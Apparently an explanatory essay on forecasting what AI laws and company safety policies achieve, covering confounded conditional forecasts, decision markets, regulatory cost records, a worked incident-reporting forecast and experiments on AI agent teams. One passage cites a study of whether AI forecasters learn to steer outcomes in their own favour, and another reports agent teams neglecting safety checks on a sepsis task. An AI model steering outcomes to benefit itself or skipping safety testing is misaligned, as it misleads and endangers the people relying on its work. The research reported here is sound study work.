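### Automated forecasts as a trigger for regulation

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving conditional forecasts legal force. A government agency or its contractor would build a set of forecasting models and give them access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each model would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company's work continued as planned. A high enough estimate would trigger a pause. Work would resume once the estimated risk of resuming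 had stayed low for a fixed period.

Forecasts could prompt action sooner than many companies' safety policies, which take effect when a model shows a dangerous ability in tests. Abaluck argues that waiting until then may be too late. He doesn't set a threshold for the forecast risk, but he calls a 10% chance of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable. The forecasting models would first have to match human forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark scores. When he wrote in June, the best models were still less accurate than superforecasters, but they have probably since caught up on ordinary questions about events.

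In a sample question, Abaluck asks for the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 without extra biosecurity safeguards. OpenAI might skip the safeguards because it had tested the model and found it harmless. The forecast would then be low, and a regulator who took it as the risk of skipping safeguards on any model would be badly misled.

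He acknowledges that regulators most need to know how each possible rule would change the risk, but he thinks such forecasts would depend heavily on a rule's details. The conditional forecasts would show that someone should act, but not how. They would also be hard to check when they mattered most, because a forecast of high risk would stop the work, and no one could then tell whether stopping it had prevented a disaster or the forecast had been a false alarm.

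### How a useful rule can appear harmful

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident next year. A safety rule has a 60% chance of passing after an incident and a 10% chance otherwise. Without the rule, the chance of major harm in the following years is 10% after an incident and 2% otherwise. The rule cuts both by 40%, to 6% and 1.2%.

The table divides 1,000 possible futures accordingly.

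| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures where the rule passes | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Harm among them | 6% of 180 = 10.8 | 1.2% of 70 = 0.84 | 11.64 |
| Futures where it does not | 120 | 630 | 750 |
| Harm among them | 10% of 120 = 12 | 2% of 630 = 12.6 | 24.6 |

The conditional forecasts come from the totals:

- Harm if the rule passes: 11.64/250 = 4.7%.
- Harm if it does not: 24.6/750 = 3.3%.

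To find the effect, impose the rule in all 1,000 futures, and then in none of them:

- Harm with the rule imposed: 6% of 300 plus 1.2% of 700 is 26.4, or 2.6%.
- Harm with the rule blocked: 10% of 300 plus 2% of 700 is 44, or 4.4%.

The rule lowers the risk by 1.8 points, but the conditional forecasts make the rule appear to raise it by 1.4 points. Both pairs of numbers are correct. The conditional forecasts compare mostly dangerous futures with mostly calm ones, because an incident came first in 72% of the futures where the rule passed and in only 16% of the others.

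The bias can also make a rule look more effective than it is. If an incident lowered the rule's chance of passing from 60% to 10%, perhaps because frightened governments rushed to build AI weapons instead, the conditional forecasts would be 1.5% with the rule and 5.9% without it. The gap between them would be two and a half times the true effect.

### The dispute over decision markets

Economists have argued about this problem for more than 25 years, mostly in connection with betting. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traces the idea of decision markets to an article he published in 1999. To assess an AI law, one market would pay $1 if major harm occurred, but refund all bets if the law failed to pass. A second would work the same way, but refund bets if the law passed. The two prices give the traders' estimates of the risk with the law and without it. Hanson calls government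 by such prices "futarchy".

In the invented example, well-informed traders would pay 4.7 cents in the first market and 3.3 cents in the second. Anyone who took the difference to be the law's effect would oppose the law, even though it prevents two-fifths of the harm. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post, made this objection using an example in which one foreign event affects both who wins a US election and whether the country suffers a nuclear attack.

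The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem remains even if prices make the decision, instead of politicians who react to incidents. Dynomight's example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds the bets on the other.

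Coin A is slightly better, but a trader should pay more for B if someone may discover, before the market closes, whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it's heads, B's price will rise, the organiser will flip it and she will win. If it's tails, the price will fall, the organiser won't flip it and she will get her money back. She risks little by being wrong about B, so its price is too high.

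Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, who bid B far above A. The final prices were right, because Bailey revealed B's type a day before the close. Dynomight also offers a proof that changing the payouts cannot fix the problem as long as the market cancels bets when the price is too low.

Hanson accepts that prices go wrong in cases like these, but says this happens only when new information arrives after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. Organisers can avoid this by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the time of the decision just beforehand. If the date is uncertain, they can run a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. He calls the problem rare in another post, *Decision Selection Bias*.

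*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the market's decision can itself be the new information. Suppose a market decides whether to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that the market would approve such waste only when the economy is strong, they will expect bets on "approve" to pay off in good times and bid them up, so the bull is approved. A useful bailout could be rejected for the opposite reason, because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

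No one knows how often this would happen. The essay's main evidence comes from Ford, where employees traded on whether customers would like new car features if the company tested them. Features with low or middling prices were heavily overpriced, perhaps because traders assumed that Ford would test only promising ones. But Ford may have refunded some bets, which could explain the high prices just as well. One reader of Dynomight's post replied that the distortion mainly affects options with little chance of winning, since someone whose bids make a bad option win loses money on it. If so, a market might misprice the losing options and still pick the best one.

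Much of this dispute does not matter for an AI law. Legislators do not commit to following a market price. They receive private information, and they may vote months after traders have bet, when an incident may have changed everyone's mind. Hanson warns against this sequence, so both he and his critics would conclude that prices in a public market on an AI law do not estimate its effect.

### Getting closer to an effect

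A survey can ask people to suppose that a coin toss decides whether the rule comes into force on 1 January, regardless of what has happened by then. In the example, a forecaster who takes this seriously would answer 2.6% if the toss brings the rule in and 4.4% if it keeps the rule out. This question costs no more to ask than a conditional one, and it asks for the estimate a policymaker needs. It should also specify the regulator's budget and powers, because people may otherwise imagine that a rule without political support would go unenforced.

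Forecasters can consider futures with and without an incident separately. If there is an incident, the probability of harm is 6% with the rule and 10% without it. If there is no incident, the probability is 1.2% with the rule and 2% without it. The rule reduces the probability of harm by 40% in both cases. Weighting the cases by their probabilities, 30% and 70%, gives the overall figures of 2.6% with the rule and 4.4% without it.

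This works only if the forecaster has thought of everything that affects both the vote and the harm. Suppose that half of all incidents are large. After a large incident, the rule has a 90% chance of passing, and the chance of harm without it is 15%. After a small incident, the rule has a 30% chance of passing, and the chance of harm without it is 5%. The averages are the same as before, and the rule still cuts the chance of harm by 40%. But among futures with an incident of any size, the chance of harm is now 7.5% where the rule passes and 6.3% where it does not, so the rule looks harmful again. The incident must also come before the decision. If the rule prevents later incidents, comparing only futures that had an incident would hide that benefit.

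Making some decisions about safeguards at random keeps other causes of risk from influencing those decisions, including causes nobody has thought of. Hanson suggests that a system of decision markets randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt, which does less harm than randomly adopting changes it would reject.

Traders must then bet specifically on harm in the futures where the lottery blocks the rule, as a reader of Hanson's post pointed out. Suppose the lottery blocks the rule in 5% of the futures where it would have passed. Harm in those futures is 7.8%, compared with 4.7% where the rule takes effect, which correctly reflects the rule's 40% cut. (The gap of 3.1 points is larger than the average effect of 1.8 points because the rule usually passes in dangerous times.) If traders instead bet on harm in all the futures without the rule, the lottery raises their estimate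 only from 3.28% to 3.35%, and the rule still looks harmful because that is below 4.7%.

Paying out bets only when a lottery makes the decision can also make manipulation profitable if officials consult the prices the rest of the time. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical contractor bidding up its own price in a market where a coin toss decides, and bets pay out, 1% of the time. If officials otherwise choose the bidder with the higher price four times in five, the contractor wins the contract that way 79% of the time and loses its stake 0.5% of the time. It could stake almost 160 times the value of the contract before it expected to lose money.

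A legislature is unlikely to decide a whole law by lottery, but a regulator could more easily use one for part of a law, such as choosing which companies to inspect first.

### What can be scored when only one branch happens

Metaculus lets people forecast the same question twice, once assuming the answer to another question is yes and once assuming it is no. Its announcement, *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), explains that Metaculus scores only the forecast whose assumption turns out to be true.

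Suppose one forecaster expects a 4% chance of harm with a law and 8% without it, and another expects 4% with it and 2% without. If the law passes, they get the same score whether or not the harm occurs, even though the first thinks the law halves the risk and the second thinks it doubles it.

Forecasters can also be tempted to mislead, because only forecasts about the chosen option can be scored. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that experts paid for accuracy can earn more from some decisions than from others. An expert who understands one option well and the other badly has a reason to make the familiar one look better, so that it is chosen and she is scored on it. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets even a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can profit by getting the worse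 option chosen.

A lottery can restore the incentive to be honest if it gives every option some chance and the organiser adjusts the payments. If an option has a probability p of being chosen, the organiser multiplies the payment for it by 1/p. A forecast that deserves $10 then earns $10/p with probability p, and

p × ($10/p) = $10,

however unlikely the option is. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes this method for bets on whether published findings would hold up, in a project that could afford to retest only some of the studies.

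The method requires large payments when p is small. At 5%, the $10 becomes $200 one time in 20 and nothing otherwise; at 1%, it becomes $1,000 one time in 100. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that the decision-maker also sometimes has to adopt options that the forecasts show to be worse. It proposes asking about a substitute outcome instead and choosing without a lottery. For an AI law, someone would have to find a substitute that can be observed whether or not the law passes and still shows which choice is better.

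Another option is to score forecasters against one another. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reports that AI models trained this way in a simple test environment did not learn to make predictions that changed the outcome in their own favour, even when doing so would have benefited them. Competition can reduce forecasters' incentive to steer a decision, but it does not show what would have happened under the rejected option. Some economists have also designed markets that pay out without anyone observing the outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that traders in these markets will be truthful only if they all start from the same beliefs, which is far from true of people who disagree about AI risk.

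In simulated worlds, researchers can score forecasts of what happens both with and without a safeguard, but in the real world they can observe only one of the two. Even that forecast is hard to score when the outcome is rare. The experts in the biosecurity study estimated the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with them. If the safeguards came into force and the risk stayed constant, it would take several hundred years of outcomes to tell reliably which estimate was closer to the true risk.

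## Forecasting the effects of an AI law

Researchers have checked many thousands of forecasts against the results of trials, but very few against the effects of laws. Forecasters of trials tend to overestimate benefits, and this seems to hold for laws too, since officials have more often overestimated than underestimated the benefits of rules. The trial record is less useful for estimating the size of the error, because a law applies in a new setting, companies decide for themselves how to respond to it, and nobody sees what would have happened without it.

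### From one place to another

A trial is only a rough guide even to the effects of the same programme in another place. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) examined how much effects vary between studies of 20 kinds of development programme. When Vivalt later used the same data to predict one study's effect from the others, the average error was 0.17 standard deviations (SD), larger than the average effect of 0.12 SD.

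In slides on an earlier version of the study, Vivalt (2019) attributes only 9% of the variation in results to sampling error, meaning chance variation within the trials. Most of the rest comes from differences in the places, the people and how each programme ran.

Even the direction of an effect is hard to predict from one study to another. Collins reports in *Generalisability* that one study correctly predicts whether a similar study will find a positive or negative effect 61% of the time. The 2019 slides put the figure at 67% and list three cases where it reached 90%: bed nets and malaria, conditional cash payments and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. In all three, the programme acts almost directly on the outcome. Predictions about small loans and financial training did little better than chance on most outcomes, and a loan changes a family's income only through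 many decisions. By the same reasoning, a forecast of how a reporting law will change the number of reports is more likely to be right than a forecast of how it will change the number of people harmed.

Two other patterns in Vivalt's data are reasons to lower a forecast for a law, since a law is in effect a large government programme. Government-run programmes had effects about 0.08 SD smaller, and larger programmes also had smaller effects. These patterns don't prove that government involvement weakens a programme, because governments may take on harder problems.

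A lawmaker who bases an initial forecast of a law's effect on published trials will probably overestimate it. Collins quotes DellaVigna and Linos's finding that nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in the nudge units' own trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication.

### The record of official forecasts

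Since 1981, US presidents have required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of proposed rules. Governments check such forecasts much less often than they make them. According to the OECD's *Ex post evaluation*, only 7 of its 38 member countries require periodic evaluations of all the laws their legislatures have passed. Another four require them for all major laws.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared official estimates with later studies of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) summarised newer studies. Both count an estimate as accurate if it is within roughly 25% of the later figure.

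| Estimate | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, Harrington and colleagues | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution cut, same rules | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution cut, same rules | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost of federal rules, Morgenstern | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Benefit or effectiveness of federal rules, same review | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

(The abstract of the 1999 paper gives six underestimates of total cost, but its rule-by-rule results give two.)

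Officials overestimated both costs and benefits, sometimes for the same reason. When the US workplace safety agency limited coke oven emissions in 1976, industry spent far less than the agency had forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. Workers therefore got less protection than the agency had promised.

Other cost estimates proved too high because technology became cheaper. Early industry estimates put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide from power plants as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s permits to emit a ton sold for about $150. Companies also have little reason to correct an official estimate that is too high, though they will complain about one that is too low.

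Many of the 2018 results come from a few groups of similar rules. The same five efficiency standards for household appliances account for five of the six overestimates of cost and five of the six underestimates of benefit. Officials overestimated the benefit in 10 of the 13 remaining comparisons, but most of those 10 concern a few related rules on industrial pollution. Morgenstern warns against drawing statistical conclusions from so few and such different cases.

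A forecaster can use this record to judge which way a cost forecast is likely to be wrong, but not by how much. To fit the line that corrects a forecast, she would need each forecast and result in comparable units, and Harrington and colleagues found the studies too different for a strictly quantitative analysis. The cases are also unrepresentative, because researchers study the rules for which they can get data. Eight of the 25 rules used market incentives, such as tradable permits, which are rare in regulation as a whole, and agencies overestimated the cost of seven of those eight.

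Officials have also greatly underestimated some costs. A US rule required fuel companies to blend biofuels into their fuel or buy credits from companies that had. In 2013 the price of credits exceeded the official cost estimate by as much as 1,400%, partly because officials had not allowed for delays in developing advanced biofuels. Officials who write AI rules also have to guess how fast a technology will develop.

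### What changes when the intervention is a law

**A legislature adopts a law once, for everyone it covers, so there is no comparison group.** This makes a forecast of the law's effects harder to check, but no less accurate. Someone has to estimate what would have happened without the law, and that estimate can be badly wrong. Forecasts for the 1990 US rules on sulphur dioxide missed about two million tons of emission cuts that railway deregulation and other changes would have produced without the rules. A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited those cuts to the law. Lawmakers may also act because they expect problems to grow, which distorts such comparisons just as it distorts conditional forecasts.

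**Companies respond strategically.** This makes forecasts worse because forecasters have to predict what clever people will do when their incentives change. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 major US environmental rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways than officials had expected.

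The people and companies subject to a rule can respond in ways that make it cheaper or less effective. Harrington and colleagues describe a proposed limit on a toxic chemical in cattle, which officials expected would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers found ways to adapt and destroyed only three. In another case, the workplace safety agency expected factories to remove lead from the air, but most gave their workers protective gear instead. The workers were safer, but the air remained heavily contaminated for years. An AI company might likewise meet a reporting duty by defining "incident" narrowly. If the reporting deadline runs from the moment the company notices an incident, it might also put less effort into looking for incidents.

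**Variation in enforcement** also makes forecasts worse, unless the forecaster states the level of enforcement she assumes. If a law would prevent 20 incidents with full compliance but only half the companies comply, a forecast of 20 may be twice the true effect. She can avoid part of this error by making separate forecasts for a regulator with five inspectors and one with 50.

Vague duties make enforcement still harder to predict. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, call for risk assessments but largely leave the method undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but researchers do not agree on what those are. Without an agreed standard, a regulator will struggle to prove that a company's assessment fell short.

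**The text changes.** An accurate forecast of a draft law's effects can be wrong for the final law. US agencies often soften a rule between proposing and adopting it, sometimes only days before publication, and Harrington and colleagues believe that agencies never update the cost estimate for many late changes. To deal with this, forecasters can attach each forecast to a dated version of the text and make a new one when the text changes. Nobody can then check the old forecast, because the draft will never take effect.

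**The most important outcomes are rare.** Suppose a law cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 90% with the law and 82% without it, so a decade without one is almost no evidence that the law worked. Rarity mainly makes forecasts harder to check, but it also makes them somewhat worse, because forecasters have no past cases to start from. Nuclear engineers forecast rare accidents by listing the ways a reactor can fail and estimating the chance of each. Jackson and colleagues argue that this works less well for AI systems, because people use them for so many purposes that nobody can list all the failures in advance.

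### What AI rules will cost

Compliance cost is the easiest effect of an AI law to forecast, since companies know what they pay for staff and software. *Measuring the Costs and Benefits of Regulation* (Bombardini, Trebbi and Zhang, 2024) finds that economists have made much more progress in measuring these private costs than in measuring benefits to society. Even so, official estimates of the cost of complying with AI rules have differed widely from rival estimates.

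The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. A study for the Commission put compliance at 17% of total AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance, a regulatory news service. That July, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) forecast that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and took figures from the Commission's study. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that led the study, published a reply after Mueller's figures made headlines. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called Mueller's estimate "flawed" but that his think tank stood by it.

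Part of the dispute was about what companies would do without the law. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Mueller had counted the cost of setting up a quality management system, a set of procedures for controlling how a company makes its products. Setting one up can cost hundreds of thousands of euros. The Commission left this cost out because it believed most companies making AI systems already had such a system. If a company would have paid for the system anyway, the cost is not an effect of the law.

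The other disagreement was about how much AI the law would treat as high-risk. Suppose companies invest €10 billion a year in AI, and compliance adds 17% to the cost of high-risk systems only. If a tenth of the investment is high-risk, the law costs €170 million a year. If half of it is, the law costs €850 million. The two estimates differ only in the share of investment that is high-risk, so choosing between them requires evidence about that share.

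The Commission's own two documents also differ. *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* points out that the official impact assessment excluded some kinds of cost that the supporting study had included.

California estimated the costs and benefits of a package of rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The state's privacy agency (CPPA, 2024) forecast that the package would cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1 billion a year after that. The California Department of Finance (2024) put the expected benefits at $1.5 billion in the first year, mainly from fewer cybercrimes, and an average of $18.6 billion a year over ten years. None of these figures is for the rules on automated decisions alone.

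CMC (2024) called the cost estimates "seriously understated" in comments published by the California Chamber of Commerce. The agency had counted only businesses with employees in California, and CMC thought that including companies elsewhere that sell to Californians could add several billion dollars to the first-year cost. Which businesses to count depends on whether the estimate is meant to measure the cost to California's economy or to every business under the rules.

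The forecast benefits would have to be more than 18 times too high for the package's costs to exceed its actual benefits. That is a wide margin, but the forecasts for the gym programmes were about 15 times too high. Whether the package is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on the forecast of cybercrime, not on the costs that the two sides argued about.

The agency then changed the rules. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that the changes cut the projected ten-year cost from $10 billion to $4.8 billion. Nobody can now find out whether the original forecast was accurate, because the original version of the rules never took effect. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) dates the final version to September 2025 and the first duties to January 2026, so the ten-year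 forecast will not be fully testable until about 2036. The agency could test part of it much sooner by asking a sample of businesses what they have spent.

Some researchers use language models to compare the benefits of possible AI policies. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite short stories about harm from AI as if certain policies were in force. A model that imitated ratings by members of the public then scored how severe and widespread the harm seemed. For political manipulation, they started from 31 possible measures, which can be combined in about two billion ways. They stress that the scores reflect perceived harm, not how much harm a policy would prevent, and suggest using them to choose policies for fuller study.

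### A worked forecast: reporting serious incidents

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Before that law starts, a forecaster might have to estimate how much its reporting duty will reduce serious incidents.

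*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate how much AI adds to risks such as cyberattacks. The analyst sets a baseline, splits the path to harm into steps, asks experts for a range at each step and combines the ranges. The same method can estimate the effects of a law meant to reduce harm. All the numbers below are invented, except those in the legal details.

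The forecaster first chooses an outcome, the number of serious incidents in 2027 at the companies that New York covers, using New York's definition throughout. "Safer AI" would be too vague, because people could disagree about whether it had happened. California's reporting duty applies with or without New York's, so she is forecasting the effect of adding a 72-hour deadline to a 15-day one.

She then sets a baseline of 100 incidents without the New York duty, of which the companies would report 30 to California. She should not just copy the 2026 count, because incidents may become more common as more people use more capable models.

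The duty can prevent incidents only if companies notice more of them, report more of those they notice, and someone acts on the reports. She asks 20 people about each step. Their average answers for detection and compliance are as follows.

| | Without New York's duty | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: share of incidents that companies notice | 50% | 80% |
| Compliance: share of noticed incidents that they report | 60% | 87.5% |
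| Share of all incidents reported | 30% | 70% |

To estimate the effect of the response, she asks how far incidents would fall if officials learned of every incident instead of none. Officials could, for instance, warn other companies or press for a quicker repair. The average answer is 25%. A shorter deadline adds to this effect only if someone uses the 12 days it saves.

The duty raises the share reported by 40 percentage points, so the forecast reduction is

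100 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 10 incidents.

Splitting the forecast into steps also makes errors easier to find later. Harrington and colleagues give an example in which an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, but 200 factories spend $100,000 each. The agency's total of $20 million is right, though it was wrong about both the number of factories and the spending per factory.

The 20 people also give 80% ranges. They think the rise in reporting could be anywhere from 27 to 60 points, which is a factor of 1.5 either way from 40. For the response, they give 12.5% to 50%, a factor of 2 either way from 25%. If errors in the two answers are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor for the whole forecast is

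exp(√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)²)) = 2.2.

This gives a range of about 4 to 22 incidents prevented. Murray and colleagues get such ranges by simulation: they draw a value for each step, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands of times. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give 3 to 30. That range is too wide if the errors are unrelated, because both answers will rarely be far too low or far too high together. If the same optimism influenced both answers, however, 3 to 30 is about right.

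Both ranges leave out the possibility that the law prevents nothing. The agency may not have the staff to read the reports, in which case it would respond to none of them. The law could even do harm if engineers spend the first three days writing a report instead of containing the problem.

The forecaster now shrinks the estimate, using judgement rather than a formula. She does not change her forecast of reporting, because the law acts on reporting directly. She halves the forecast response from 25% to 12.5%, because it depends on decisions by officials and other companies. The central forecast falls from 10 incidents prevented to 5. She widens the range to between 2 more incidents and 15 fewer. She should not make a separate cut for each reason to expect a smaller effect, because the reasons overlap.

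Before the law takes effect, she also writes down what would count as failure for the law and, separately, for the forecast. If the duty prevents no incidents, the law will have failed at its main purpose, but the forecast won't have been wrong, because its range included zero.

Counting incidents will not settle either question soon. If incidents happen independently, a yearly total of around 100 varies by about 10 by chance. Comparing the years before and after the law would require about 15 years of data on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 100 to 90 incidents a year, and about 60 years on each side for a fall to 95. AI will have changed greatly by then, so the forecaster also makes predictions about the steps.

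| Outcome in 2027 | Forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time from noticing an incident to reporting it | 3 days | 2 to 6 days |
| Share of incidents reported | 70% | 57% to 90% |
| Share of reports that lead officials to warn another company | 20% | 5% to 40% |

If the misses are unrelated, even a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least one of three such ranges about half the time, but two or more only about one time in ten. It is therefore reasonable to count two or more misses as failure. The forecaster also names the data she will use and the person who will judge the result. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies choose the outcomes, methods and data for a later evaluation when they adopt a rule, because a thorough evaluation is hard without such a plan.

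### Why reports can rise while incidents fall

Suppose the experts' original forecast is exactly right. Incidents fall from 100 to 90, and the share that companies report rises from 30% to 70%.

| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the duty | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| With the duty | 90 | 70% | 63 |

Reports more than double even though the law has prevented a tenth of the incidents. A journalist who treats reports as incidents will wrongly conclude that AI became twice as dangerous after New York acted. Officials can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If incidents rise to 130 but companies learn to define them narrowly and report only 20%, officials receive 26 reports and may conclude that the law is working.

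To avoid the trap, someone has to estimate the share reported without relying on the companies. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. For AI incidents, the second catch could be a list that auditors, journalists and whistleblowers compile. If they find 20 incidents and companies had reported 14 of them, the share reported is about 70%, and the total is about

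63 / 0.70 = 90.

This estimate is rough because the second list has only 20 incidents. The data are consistent with a share from 46% to 88%, and so with a total of about 70 to 140. The method also assumes that companies are no more likely to report incidents that outsiders find than other incidents. They probably are more likely to, because an incident already in the newspapers is hard to hide. If so, the true share is below 70% and the true total is above 90.

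### What comparing states can reveal

The obvious way to test a state law is to compare that state with others, which works when the law applies to some companies and not others. Morgenstern describes a study of US rules on toxic pollution from paper mills, which compared mills covered by the rules with mills that weren't. It found that chloroform emissions fell by almost exactly as much as officials had forecast, though some other pollutants fell by only about half as much or didn't clearly fall.

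AI companies are harder to compare in this way. Laws in New York and California cover largely the same few developers, and each developer usually offers the same models across the country. If a company improves its monitoring because of New York's law, users in Texas benefit too, so comparing the two states would wrongly suggest that the law did nothing. Collecting figures from all 50 states does not help, since they describe the same few companies 50 times. Companies outside the law may also change their behaviour because they compete with those inside it, a problem that Morgenstern raises for environmental rules.

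The different start dates are more useful. Throughout 2026, the companies had 15 days to report under California's law, and from January 2027 they have 72 hours under New York's. If the typical delay drops from 11 days in late 2026 to three days in early 2027, the new deadline is the most likely cause, because AI progress would not suddenly make companies file faster in the same month. The change could be hard to see if companies switch to the shorter deadline early. A sudden change could also be partly due to a similar Illinois law that, according to The Paypers, starts at the beginning of 2027. The start date is much less useful for measuring the effect on harm, because incidents would fall slowly, as companies learned from the reports, and other causes would have time to affect the number.

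The revenue threshold also allows a comparison between developers just above $500 million and those just below it. Few companies will be close to the threshold. With two on each side, there is a one in six chance that both companies above it would report faster than both below it even if the law had no effect. Following a single company as its revenue passes $500 million may be more informative, because one company's staff and products will probably change less over that period than they differ between companies. If the company starts reporting within three days only after passing the threshold, the law probably changed how it reports. Whether the faster reports prevented any harm would still depend on what officials did with them.

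## Forecasting the effects of an AI company's safety policy

An AI company can test many of its own safety rules, which a legislature can rarely do with a law. It can apply a rule to randomly chosen teams, tasks or users and have a result within weeks. It cannot do this with its biggest commitments, such as a promise to pause development. Forecasts of what those commitments achieve are about as hard to check as forecasts about a law, and they usually come from the company itself.

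### Which policies a company can randomize

| Policy | Can the company randomize it? |
|---|---|
| Telling a model to report problems it notices | Yes, by task |
| Requiring a second reviewer for risky code | Yes, by project |
| Having more staff check alerts from monitoring software | Yes, by shift |
| Pausing development until safeguards are ready | No, because the company makes the decision once |
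| Setting a capability threshold that triggers stricter safeguards | No, because the threshold covers every model |
| Publishing a safety framework, which some state laws now require anyway | No, because all its rivals can read it |

Rules for AI agents are the easiest to test, because a company can run the same task hundreds of times with fresh copies of a model. Human staff who are given a rule talk to colleagues in the comparison group, so the company has to randomize whole teams, and it may not have many.

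A company that cannot randomize a commitment can often still test part of it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had kept releasing them. But the company could try a planned safeguard on half of its internal tasks and use the result to forecast what the extra time will achieve.

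### Naming a safety lead for a team of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested rules of this kind on teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Their safety score was the share of sepsis cases the software caught among 100 test patients.

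In another task, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles. They had to balance views against misinformation, and their safety score was the share of the top 50 articles that were not misinformation.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The researchers randomly assigned different ways of organising the work and ran most of them about 30 times with each of five models. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

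| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was a programmer whom the manager made responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change anyone's work. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems.

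Which intervention worked better depended on the task. The safety lead gained more than the group chat on the sepsis task, but the group chat gained more on the news task. Only the lead and the document together did well on both. The effect also depended on the model. On the sepsis task, naming a lead gained 79 points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and nothing with the older Opus 4.1. A company that had tested the rule only on Opus 4.1 would probably have dropped it.

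Sepsis scores had a standard deviation of 27 points, so a comparison for a single model with 30 runs per group can reliably detect only gains of about 20 points or more. Detecting a gain of 10 points would take about 115 runs per group, which is still far easier to arrange than testing a law in 115 similar countries.

Srinivasan and colleagues also looked at why the lead helped. On the sepsis task, agents in teams with a lead were more likely than those in ordinary teams to run the finished software on real data, and to try to fix it when they saw it missing patients. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it account for 76% of the lead's gain, but only 6% of the document's. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gains, because the researchers did not assign those behaviours at random.

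The paper reports no forecasts made before the experiment, so nobody knows whether experts would have picked the safety lead. It also tested about a dozen changes, and the one that performs best among that many tends to look more effective than it is. If all twelve had been useless, there would still have been roughly a one in four chance that at least one showed a statistically significant benefit. The lead and document together helped significantly on both tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but their true effect may be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

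### A forecast to lock before the test

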